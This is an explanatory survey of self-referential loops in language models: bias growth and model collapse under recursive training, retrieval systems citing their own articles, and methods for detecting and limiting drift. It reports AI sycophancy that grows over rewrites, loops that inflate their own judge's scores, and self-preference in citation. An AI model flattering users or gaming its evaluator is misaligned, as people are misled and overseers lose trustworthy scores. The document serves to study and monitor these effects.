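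Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested gender bias with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had generated. Some of these continued the opening of a human biography ("seeded"), and others followed three complete examples ("few-shot"). To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between two professions for each held-out human biography. If it recognises 90% of female nurses but only 70% of male ones, the difference for nurses is 20 points. The overall gap is the average of the squared differences across professions:

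| Cycle | Seeded, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, continued | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 17.51 | 16.36 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 17.40 | 18.82 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 14.15 | 15.64 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 18.34 | 13.93 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 17.92 | 13.45 | 18.90 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows the usual signs of damage. The first cycle supports this, since the gap widened in all four conditions while the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points or not at all. This is further evidence against relying on incoherence as a warning.

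The evidence for continued growth is weaker. In the seeded runs that restarted, the gap jumped once and then fluctuated, which looks more like settling than steady growth. In the continued few-shot runs, the gap returned almost to its starting value. By then the model scored about 25% on the knowledge test, no better than guessing, so the gap may have shrunk because the model had become worse at everything. Restarting reduced the peak gap in the seeded runs but not in the few-shot runs, where the final gap was larger with restarts than without.

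### How rare content disappears

Model collapse is a different process, in which models trained on generated text lose rare content and produce less varied output. This can happen without any bias toward common content. Suppose a model learns word frequencies from a 1,000-word text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing each word at random with those frequencies. The next model learns only from the new text, so it loses any word that wasn't drawn.

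Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the probability that a word with frequency p is missing from a text of M words:

P(missing) = (1 − p)^M

A word that appears once in the original has a frequency of 0.001, so its chance of disappearing in the first round is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. It also has a 37% chance of appearing once again and a 26% chance of appearing more often. These possibilities average out to one appearance, so nothing pushes the word towards extinction. But once its count reaches zero, no later model can learn it. Following the same process for ten rounds gives these approximate chances of loss:

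| Appearances in the original text | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 3 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 42% |
| 50 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Riis calls this process drift, the term population geneticists use when a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance. Drift in this sense doesn't systematically make any single word more or less common, but it reduces the variety of the whole vocabulary over time because words that disappear never return.

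A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the idea widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model even then, first on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on text from its predecessors. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity averaged 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations had no real data. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by writing about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

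In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when rare content starts to disappear, from late collapse, when the output has little in common with the original data. Their experiment may exaggerate how fast collapse happens, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This gave unusual wording less chance of surviving than random sampling would have. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that GPT-2 produced repetitive sequences after long training on its own outputs.

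### Whether real data prevents collapse

Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not be the only reason. But later work supports the idea that keeping the original data helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing old data at each generation to accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data and everything generated since. Across a range of model sizes and designs, replacing the data led towards collapse but accumulating it did not.

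A simplified case shows why. Suppose each model estimates a single average, such as sentence length, and then generates a new batch of sentences around its estimate. Each batch is the same size and adds a random error with variance v. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full:

variance after k generations = k·v

If the batches accumulate, batch k is only one of k, so its error moves the overall average by 1/k as much. Variance depends on the square of that fraction:

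variance after k generations = v·( 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k² )

After ten generations, the variance is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation, which is the training equivalent of the append rule. The variance keeps growing with replacement, but with accumulation it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

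Researchers disagree about whether such a result counts as avoiding collapse. The variance stops growing, but it stays up to 64% higher than with real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulation as a remedy but warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. The two claims are compatible if "collapse" covers any lasting loss of performance. *Position* (2025) argues that the term doesn't mean what many people think. Its critics could reply that a false alarm does less harm than an internet full of poor synthetic text.

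### What filters preserve

The resampling example treats every generated word equally, but people and companies usually choose which text to publish or train on. Riis analyses this choice with simple models that predict each word from the few before it. If the models' typical output is published, the text loses any structure that depends on a longer memory. If text is selected for a quality that short-memory models can't produce by themselves, such as correctness over a longer passage, some of that structure can survive indefinitely. The proofs don't apply directly to modern language models, which have much longer memories, but they show how selection can change what a loop preserves.

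Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a similar idea in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using two models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original model on them to produce the next generation. Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, typically disappeared after about four generations, while basic sentence structures lasted for nearly nine.

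Collapse and amplification can happen together. As the models lost rare irregular verb forms, they used the already common regular endings more often. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, although the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regularity of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87.

Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In LLaMA-2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation gave a similar score, 0.33. Keeping the best 70%, as judged by a larger model on tasks such as answering questions about the passage, left the score at 0.48. Both filters kept the same share of passages, so the difference came from which passages they kept. This supports the view that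 feedback matters, although the quality filter slowed the growth of regular endings without stopping it.

The theoretical study *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also predicts that repeated training can settle on structured data instead of degrading it, though its networks are far simpler than language models.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), however, cites evidence that filtering training data with a reward model can turn repeated retraining into a hidden form of preference optimisation. If the filter favours flattering answers, even supervised fine-tuning might increase sycophancy. Roe and colleagues trained on unfiltered answers, so the low rates of amplification in those experiments may not hold for companies that select data by user ratings.

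### When a search tool finds the model's own articles

Many chatbots answer questions by searching for documents and adding them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates what happens when those documents include articles based on the model's earlier answers. The simulation used 1,019 questions, such as who the best current Twitch streamers are and how to improve a personal brand, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited.

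In each round, a model answered the question ten times. The researchers then had it expand one or more answers into articles and made these available as sources. In "replace all", the articles replaced every source. In "replace one", a single article replaced one original source per round. In "search", each round added a new article to a growing pool, and a search tool picked the most relevant passages.

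For questions that compare people, products or places, collapse meant that all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For the more general questions, it meant that every pair of answers in a sample said essentially the same thing. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, or 79.6%, ended in collapse. The table shows the comparison of the three designs with GPT-5.2 Chat:

| Design | Comparison questions collapsed, start | Comparison questions collapsed, end | General questions collapsed, start | General questions collapsed, end |
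|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace one | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most "replace one" simulations. In a control with no self-written articles, Druck and Smith found no collapse, so repeated answering alone doesn't explain the result.

Replacing just one source with a self-written article caused 23% of the comparison questions to collapse, not far below the 29% when every source was self-written. The model cited its own articles 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human-written ones.

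Measured quality does not fully explain why the model cited its own articles more often. GPT-5.2 rated those articles higher on most measures, especially on how directly they answered the question, so Druck and Smith compared only documents with perfect scores for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these, the model cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the original pages. In a regression that accounted for eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-written added nothing.

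This fits the self-bias that models show when they score their own work, but it doesn't prove that they recognise or prefer their own style. A self-written article also contains the answer the model had just reached from nearly the same sources, so it may be the easiest document to agree with. Druck and Smith did not test whether a model would cite another model's article as often as its own. If it did, the cause would probably be the matching answer rather than authorship.

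Which answer survives partly depends on chance. In nine runs of the Twitch question, different streamers remained each time. Names that appeared in more of the first answers were more likely to last, but even those that appeared in all ten dropped out about 7–10% of the time. Names disappear by chance, like the rare word in the resampling example, but here the model's preference for its own articles speeds up the loss.

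Real search results would probably narrow more slowly than the simulated ones, because the simulations added no new human-written pages and two of the three designs guaranteed that the model would see its own articles. Both researchers also work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it tracks how AI systems respond to prompts. But the AI-written pages needed for such a loop already exist. An AI-text detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) also warn that AI-written pages could come to dominate search results.

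Druck and Smith measured whether answers became more alike, not whether they became more flattering, certain or extreme. An experiment on amplification could start with one slightly overconfident article among the sources and track how certain the answers are in later rounds.

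## How drift can be detected

The bicycle-lane paragraph might go from "may reduce accidents" to "puts lives at risk" without changing much in any single round. A program that compares each output only with the previous one can therefore miss the whole shift. Suppose it scores how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, and flags any change of more than 0.05 in one round. If the score rises by 0.03 in each of twelve rounds, the program flags nothing, even though the total rise is 0.36.

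Embedding distances between consecutive rounds can hide even more drift, because they don't add up linearly. For example, an arrow that turns only 10 degrees in the same direction each round is at a right angle to its starting position after nine rounds.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because random sampling causes small changes in most rounds. A very sensitive alarm would keep going off even in a loop that isn't drifting.

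Wu and colleagues' suggestion to stop a loop after two rounds with little change has the same weakness. A text that grew 1.9% longer every round would stay within their limits each time, yet it would be twice as long after 37 rounds.

Small changes between rounds also don't show that a text is correct. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models repeatedly refined their reasoning. They kept changing words and sentence structure, but the meaning of their answers changed less and less, and wrong answers stayed wrong.

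One remedy is to add up the small changes. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to find the point at which a model's reasoning becomes confident. It keeps a running total that starts at 0 and can't go below it:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + Z(t) )

Z(t) is the evidence from step t that a shift has happened. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after a shift to its probability without one. A simpler version for loops takes the change in a score at each step, subtracts an allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total. If the allowance is 0.01 and the score rises by 0.03 at each step, the total goes to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.06, so an alarm set at 0.05 sounds after the third step.

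This works only if each change has a plus or minus sign. Distances are never negative, so adding them up would also set off the alarm in a loop that flips back and forth between two versions. And if the drift is slower than the allowance, the total never leaves 0. Comparing the output directly with the first version avoids both problems.

### A monitoring procedure

Someone who wants to monitor a loop could do the following:

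1. **Keep the first version.** Save both the original text and the model's first output, because a large part of the change can happen in round 1.
2. **Compare every round with it.** Measure the distance in meaning, and also score any property that matters for the task, such as certainty.
3. **Track size.** Record the total number of words, lines of code or list items, as well as the change since the last round.
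4. **Use a fresh judge.** Have a model that hasn't seen the loop's history score each version several times, and keep its scores out of the loop.
5. **Run control loops.** Repeat the loop from the same start without the thing under suspicion, such as a new instruction or an inserted document.
6. **Compare groups of outputs.** Run the loop on many texts and test whether the later outputs could come from the same distribution as the first-round outputs.

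For the last step, Perez and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in their telephone game, with 100 texts from each round. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max | F₁(x) − Fₜ(x) |

F₁(x) is the share of first-round texts with a score of at most x, Fₜ(x) is the same share for round t, and D is the largest gap between the two at any x. If 40% of first-round texts but 65% of tenth-round texts have at most 200 words, D is at least 0.25. With 100 texts in each group, a D of about 0.19 is enough for significance at the 5% level. In most of the conditions tested, later texts differed more and more from the first-round distribution. Reading difficulty, for example, was about the same after one pass but very different after many.

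That test looks at one property at a time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole outputs instead. Applied to a loop, their statistic would be

average similarity within round 1 + average similarity within round t − 2 × average similarity between the two rounds

where the similarity of two outputs is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the average is 30 within each round but only 22 between them, the statistic is 16. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a value, the tester shuffles the outputs between the two groups and recalculates it many times.

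Gao and colleagues designed a test for whether a company has altered the model behind its service. It detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten outputs for each of 25 prompts. They didn't try it on loops in which a model repeatedly pushes its own output further, and a positive result would show only that the outputs had changed, not how.

### A worked log

In this invented example, the person writing about bicycle lanes adds "leave no room for doubt" to the request for a more persuasive paragraph. The loop scores each version out of 10. A fresh judge also scores each version, and the table shows the judge's average over several ratings.

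| Round | Words | Certainty | Change since last round | Change since round 1 | Loop's own score | Fresh judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.40 | – | – | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 126 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 131 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 138 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 8.6 | 5.8 |

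The writer first ran 20 control loops without the added line. Over six rounds, none of them moved more than 0.08 from its first certainty score, so the writer set the certainty alarm at 0.08. If the added line had no effect, the chance that the loop with it would move further than all 20 controls would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. Another alarm goes off if the fresh judge's score falls more than 0.5 below its highest value while the loop's own score is still rising.

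The certainty alarm should sound in round 4, when the total change reaches 0.11. This is a reason to reread the paragraph, but it doesn't prove that the text is worse, since the writer asked for less doubt. The judge's alarm should sound in round 5, when the judge's score is 0.6 below its peak. The writer should then stop and go back to version 3.

An alarm for changes of more than 0.05 in one round would never have gone off. Neither would an alarm for texts that grow by half, since the paragraph grew by only 25%. The loop's own score is best in round 6, when the fresh judge's score is lowest. The writer should have version 3 scored again before using it, because the highest of six noisy scores is probably a little too high.

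### What each signal misses

Distance from the first version can be large even when nothing important has changed. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), researchers gradually reworded programming tasks and measured how far the models' explanations moved from the first one. They considered distances above about 0.30 noticeable to a human reader. More than half of the explanations that moved at least that far came with code that still passed the original tests. An important change can also produce only a small distance, as when "may" becomes "is".

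A text can keep a steady length while its wording changes, as GPT-4o's prompt did in Stroganov's longest run, so its length is a weak sign of whether its content has changed.

A judge that can't see the history avoids the inflated scores that Pan and colleagues found when it could. Even one earlier score can affect a judgement. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the ratings of seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

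In follow-up tests, neither a warning to ignore the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect. The exact score also made little difference, so the judges may have been reacting mostly to the fact that someone had already rejected the text. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise ratings.

A judge that hasn't seen the history can still favor the same kinds of output as the generator. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that this bias can extend to other models from the judge's family, which is a reason to use a judge from another company. Agreement with people on a few examples also doesn't establish that a judge is reliable. Wahi describes a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

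The judge can also change during a long project. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three judges on research proposals. The newer Mistral judge still wrote comments specific to each of 300 proposals but gave 93% of them the same score, so almost any loop it scored would seem to have settled.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of texts with human scores and having the current judge rescore them regularly. The loop can't alter these texts, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. This method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs.

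Li also shows how frequent checking causes false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if someone runs it once. When Li repeated such a test after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake grows when the data contradict the claim. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however often someone checks.

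Detecting drift also takes more than one or two control loops, because of the stochastic floor that Kaplanski measured. Zhang and Yang had a model revise 40 proposals for six rounds using a judge's feedback, and compared the results with 20 controls that received only generic requests to revise. The difference looked significant after nine controls but disappeared with all 20.

Zhang and Yang's experiment combined several steps of the procedure. Fresh ratings showed a real gain of 0.30 standard deviations over the six rounds. A judge from another model family scored revisions based on feedback only 0.06 standard deviations above the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and Yang found no sign that the loop had exploited its own judge, but they could rule out only effects of 0.26 standard deviations or more. The judges had no memory of earlier rounds, which may explain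 the contrast with the essay experiment. No people rated the revised proposals, so the experiment could not have detected a preference that all the judges shared.

### How much data an alarm needs

Some signals can improve while a model's answers get worse. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), models had to track information such as warehouse stock over 100-turn dialogues, with their own earlier replies in the input. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 9% after turn 20, while the similarity between its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had probably settled on a wrong record and was reasoning consistently from it.

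An alarm based on accuracy would need someone who knows the right answers, and even then one conversation contains little data. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a single check can reliably detect:

smallest fall = ( 1.64·σ₀ + 0.84·σ₁ ) / √(m·W)

Here m is the number of conversations, W is the number of recent turns in the average, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the fall. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable fall is 24 points with one conversation and 10 points with six.

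A monitor that checks every turn needs stricter limits to avoid false alarms. In Şenol's simulations of such monitors, a single conversation was enough to detect only falls of about 50 points. Detecting a 20-point fall took six conversations, and detecting a 10-point fall took 18. People who run many similar loops can therefore detect much smaller drift by pooling them than by watching each one alone.

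The alarm also needs a baseline from before the drift began. In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy fell from the start, so even the early turns were a poor baseline. The same problem arises in a rewriting loop if the model makes its worst change in round 1.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) points out that rules written in advance can miss any kind of drift that nobody thought to forbid.

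### Detecting flattery from inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for drift there as well as in the text. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a short rewriting loop to build a detector for sycophancy based on this activity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, questions from people who had described themselves and their views. The model first wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it three times, each time making its previous version more flattering and agreeable. Starting again from the neutral answer, it also made three successive rewrites, each more dismissive than the last.

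Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy. In a separate test, a judge model rated particular traits from 0 to 4:

| Version | Judged sycophancy | Length in tokens | Overt flattery | Submissive language | Agreement with user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third rewrite away | −9.22 | 351 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Second rewrite away | −8.52 | 396 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
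| First rewrite away | −5.78 | 412 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Neutral | 6.04 | 454 | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| First rewrite towards | 9.70 | 431 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.68 |
| Second rewrite towards | 9.88 | 394 | 4.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Third rewrite towards | 9.50 | 370 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The rank correlation between the order of the versions and their sycophancy scores was 0.887, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The neutral answers were the longest, and answers got shorter towards either end of the order, so a check for increasing length would have missed the flattery.

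The correlation is weaker evidence of steady growth than it seems. A judge could reach 0.93 even if it gave all three flattering versions the same score and could tell only whether an answer was neutral or which way the model had rewritten it. The sycophancy score was already near the top of the scale after one flattering rewrite and dipped slightly after the third, but submissive language was still increasing. One answer began "Dearest Supreme Being" after its third rewrite, which suggests that the text could become more extreme after the overall score had stopped rising.

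To build the detector, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The layer they chose has 4,096 of these numbers for each token, and most are hard to interpret individually. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activations into 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active at a time on average. Some features correspond to recognisable patterns, such as strings of grand titles.

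The researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the answers at each level. They kept a feature as a sign of sycophancy if its average never fell from one level to the next:

a(0) ≤ a(1) ≤ a(2) ≤ a(3)

Here a(0) is the average for neutral answers and a(3) is the average after three flattering rewrites. Features for rejection were selected in the same way from the other three rewrites. This filter is loose because four different numbers in random order rise at every step one time in 24, and there were thousands of features to choose from.

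The researchers therefore compared the selected features with 1,000 random sets of the same size. The total activation of the selected features correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery, compared with an average of 0.19 for the random sets. But for agreement with the user's beliefs, the correlation was only 0.03, no better than chance. The detector would probably detect gushing praise but could miss a model that calmly agrees with something false.

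A simple classifier then used the selected features to sort answers into rejecting, neutral and sycophantic. Two Gemini models did the same from the text, with a rubric and examples. The table shows their accuracy on the original kind of question and in three new domains:

| Method | Original questions | Non-US policy | Office life | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 86.8% |
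| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Best classifier without the filter | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Classifier with the filter | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The filter made no difference on the original questions but helped in the new domains. The classifier also gives the same result every time, whereas a judge's answers can vary.

The comparison is unfair to the judges, because the classifier trained on answers with these labels while the judges had to apply a written definition. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model had rewritten it to be sycophantic, whether or not a person would have rated it that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the supposedly neutral answers an average sycophancy score of 6.04, so when a judge called one of them sycophantic, the label may have been wrong.

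The test also used only neutral answers and the third rewrite in each direction, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a slight increase in flattery early in a loop, when detection would be most useful. Three rewrites each way are too few to show where a longer loop would end, and the results come from one small model. Training on human preferences may have made both Llama and Gemini tolerant of flattery, even though they come from different companies, and there were no human ratings to check this.

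People who use a model only through a company's website or programming interface usually can't see its activations, so they would have to look for drift in the text it writes.

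## How drift can be limited

Monitoring can detect drift only after it has begun. Preventing drift requires changing the loop itself: when it ends, which version it keeps, what the model sees each round, who evaluates the output, or how the model works internally. Researchers have tested some of these changes in real loops, but support for others comes only from single reviews, ordinary conversations or theory.

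### When to stop

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the number of rounds. It takes no extra work and limits every kind of drift, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. But it can stop the process while the text is still improving, and it does not reduce drift in the first round, where much of the change often happens.

A minimum required gain is more flexible, because the loop continues only while another round is likely to be worth its price. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, derived the best rule of this kind. If x is the current score from 0 to 1, β is the value of a perfect score to the user and c is the cost of a round, the loop should stop when

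β · ( expected gain from one more round at score x ) ≤ c

If a perfect score is worth 20 cents and a round costs 1 cent, another round is worth running only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.05. The rule needs to consider only the next round, because the loop always keeps its best version and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. Once a round isn't worth 1 cent, no later round will be either, so the loop can stop at a fixed score. In many other stopping problems, the rule must also consider later rounds, because a small gain now could lead to a larger one.

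The researchers tested this on code, running Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models for up to ten rounds. A program scored 0 if it failed its tests, and otherwise its score depended on its time and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily. On 50 new problems, the threshold gave better value than any fixed limit from one to six rounds. The best fixed limit varied with how much the user valued quality.

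This rule needs an accurate score. In the earlier essay example, padding added 0.3 points to the judged gain in every round, so a required gain of 0.3 would never have stopped the loop, although the essay stopped improving after round 2. A limit of two rounds would have worked better. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping a loop once the edits become small. Their rule doesn't need a score, but it can miss slow growth.

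Another option is to let the model decide when to stop. In the unguided runs of Lee and colleagues, most models stopped revising after three or four rounds, but even the best model met every requirement on fewer than a third of the problems. Stroganov's results suggest that this decision depends heavily on the model, since the two Claude models always declared themselves finished and GPT-4o almost never did. Letting a model end the conversation can still be useful when there is no task to finish. It prevented the spiritual phase in most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.

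### Keeping the best version

A loop can also save every version and return the one with the highest score. This protects against a bad last round and costs only some storage and one evaluation per round. It worked in the coding experiment, where tests supplied the scores. Whether it works elsewhere depends on how the evaluator's errors change from version to version, as this invented example shows:

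| Version | Real quality | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Evaluator A scores every version 3 points too high but still picks version 2, the best one. Evaluator B starts out accurate but increasingly overrates the text as it becomes longer and more emphatic, so it picks version 4, which is worse than version 1. Overrating every version by the same amount doesn't change which one is picked, but overrating that grows as the text drifts can.

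In Xu and colleagues' translation loops, this kind of selection raised the scores without improving the translations. It is safer to have a fresh judge choose at the end from the saved versions and the original text.

### Restating the task

A model in a loop can drift from its original task, either because the prompt no longer contains the task or because later messages outweigh it. Dongre and colleagues tested whether reminding the model of its task helps. In one test, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later turns pushed it toward a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. The researchers restated the goal twice during each conversation and measured how far the model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1.

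Reminders usually reduced this distance immediately, but in some cases the drift later resumed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level at which the distance settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. A judge's ratings of the models rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5.

The recurrence from the first section shows why a single reminder might wear off. With a = 0.3 and s = 0.4, a text settles at 0.5 superlatives per sentence. If a reminder given once lowers that number by 0.12, the text is still 0.048 below 0.5 in the next round and 0.019 below in the one after. But if the same reminder appears in every round, a falls to 0.18 and the text settles at 0.18/0.6 = 0.3. Repeating a reminder adds only a few words to each prompt, so there is little reason to give it just once.

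A reminder helps only if the original task contains some limit. "Make it more persuasive" pushes the bicycle-lane paragraph towards certainty, so repeating that request would not stop the drift. The writer would instead have to repeat a constraint, such as "keep every claim exactly as certain as it is in the original", and include the original paragraph for comparison. Dongre and colleagues didn't test this kind of reminder, but stricter instructions reduced the loss of facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains, which suggests that such a reminder could help.

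### Editing instead of rewriting

Each time a model rewrites a whole text, it can lose any part of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked on tasks in simulated apps, such as email and a file system, and kept notes on what it had learned. A model rewrote all the notes at every step. At step 60, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, which was lower than the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes.

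An alternative called ACE stores the model's notes as separate bullet points, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. One instance of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new bullet points. An ordinary program then adds these to the notes and removes near-duplicates. Since no model rewrites all the notes, a single bad step can't erase them.

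On the simulated apps, the agent's average score was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 with ACE but no incremental updates, and 70.3 with ACE and incremental updates. The incremental updates accounted for most of the gain. This is good evidence from an actual loop, but the collapse at step 61 is a single case from a different note-taking system.

The average score rose from 61.3 with one round of reflection on each attempt to 67.6 with five, then fell to 65.2 with ten. The 2.4-point drop may be noise, because ACE with up to five rounds scored 70.3 in the other comparison, 2.7 points higher than in this one.

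Incremental notes have two main drawbacks. They get long, and using them more than doubled the text the agent read, though reusing stored computations can greatly reduce the computation this requires. They can also preserve mistakes just as well as useful lessons. On a financial labelling task, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.7% when the researchers made every lesson deliberately harmful, but it still rose to 76.1% when one lesson in five was harmful.

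Giving a model editing tools is not enough to get these benefits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models change documents and then undo the changes, which should have restored the originals. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again. After ten such pairs of edits, even the three best models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

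Four of the models also did the tasks with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and their results were about 6 points worse on average. The models could have made targeted changes but often didn't, favouring the tool that writes files over running code. Many of the tasks also required reorganising a whole document, which is hard to do with local edits. The result is compatible with ACE's success because in ACE a program enforces the small changes.

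This experiment also shows why a safeguard needs to be tested over many edits. GPT-5's score fell from 91.5 after the first pair of edits to 48.3 after the tenth, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

For the bicycle-lane paragraph, the model could propose changes to individual sentences and a program could insert them. That would protect the rest of the paragraph, but the model could still replace the word "may", because that only requires a change to a single sentence.

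### Separate histories and independent reviewers

In their essay experiment, Pan and colleagues found that giving the author and judge different histories seemed to reduce score inflation. They tested this in a loop, but with only one old model.

Starting a new session for each review takes little effort, but the benefit may be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A first review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to distinguish the two. Even the fresh session found only about 27% of the errors. Song excluded one set of results because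 its records could not be verified, and the study tested only reviews, not revisions made after them.

Using a different model as the reviewer may help more. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a system in which one model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises it if it is rejected. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of its correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

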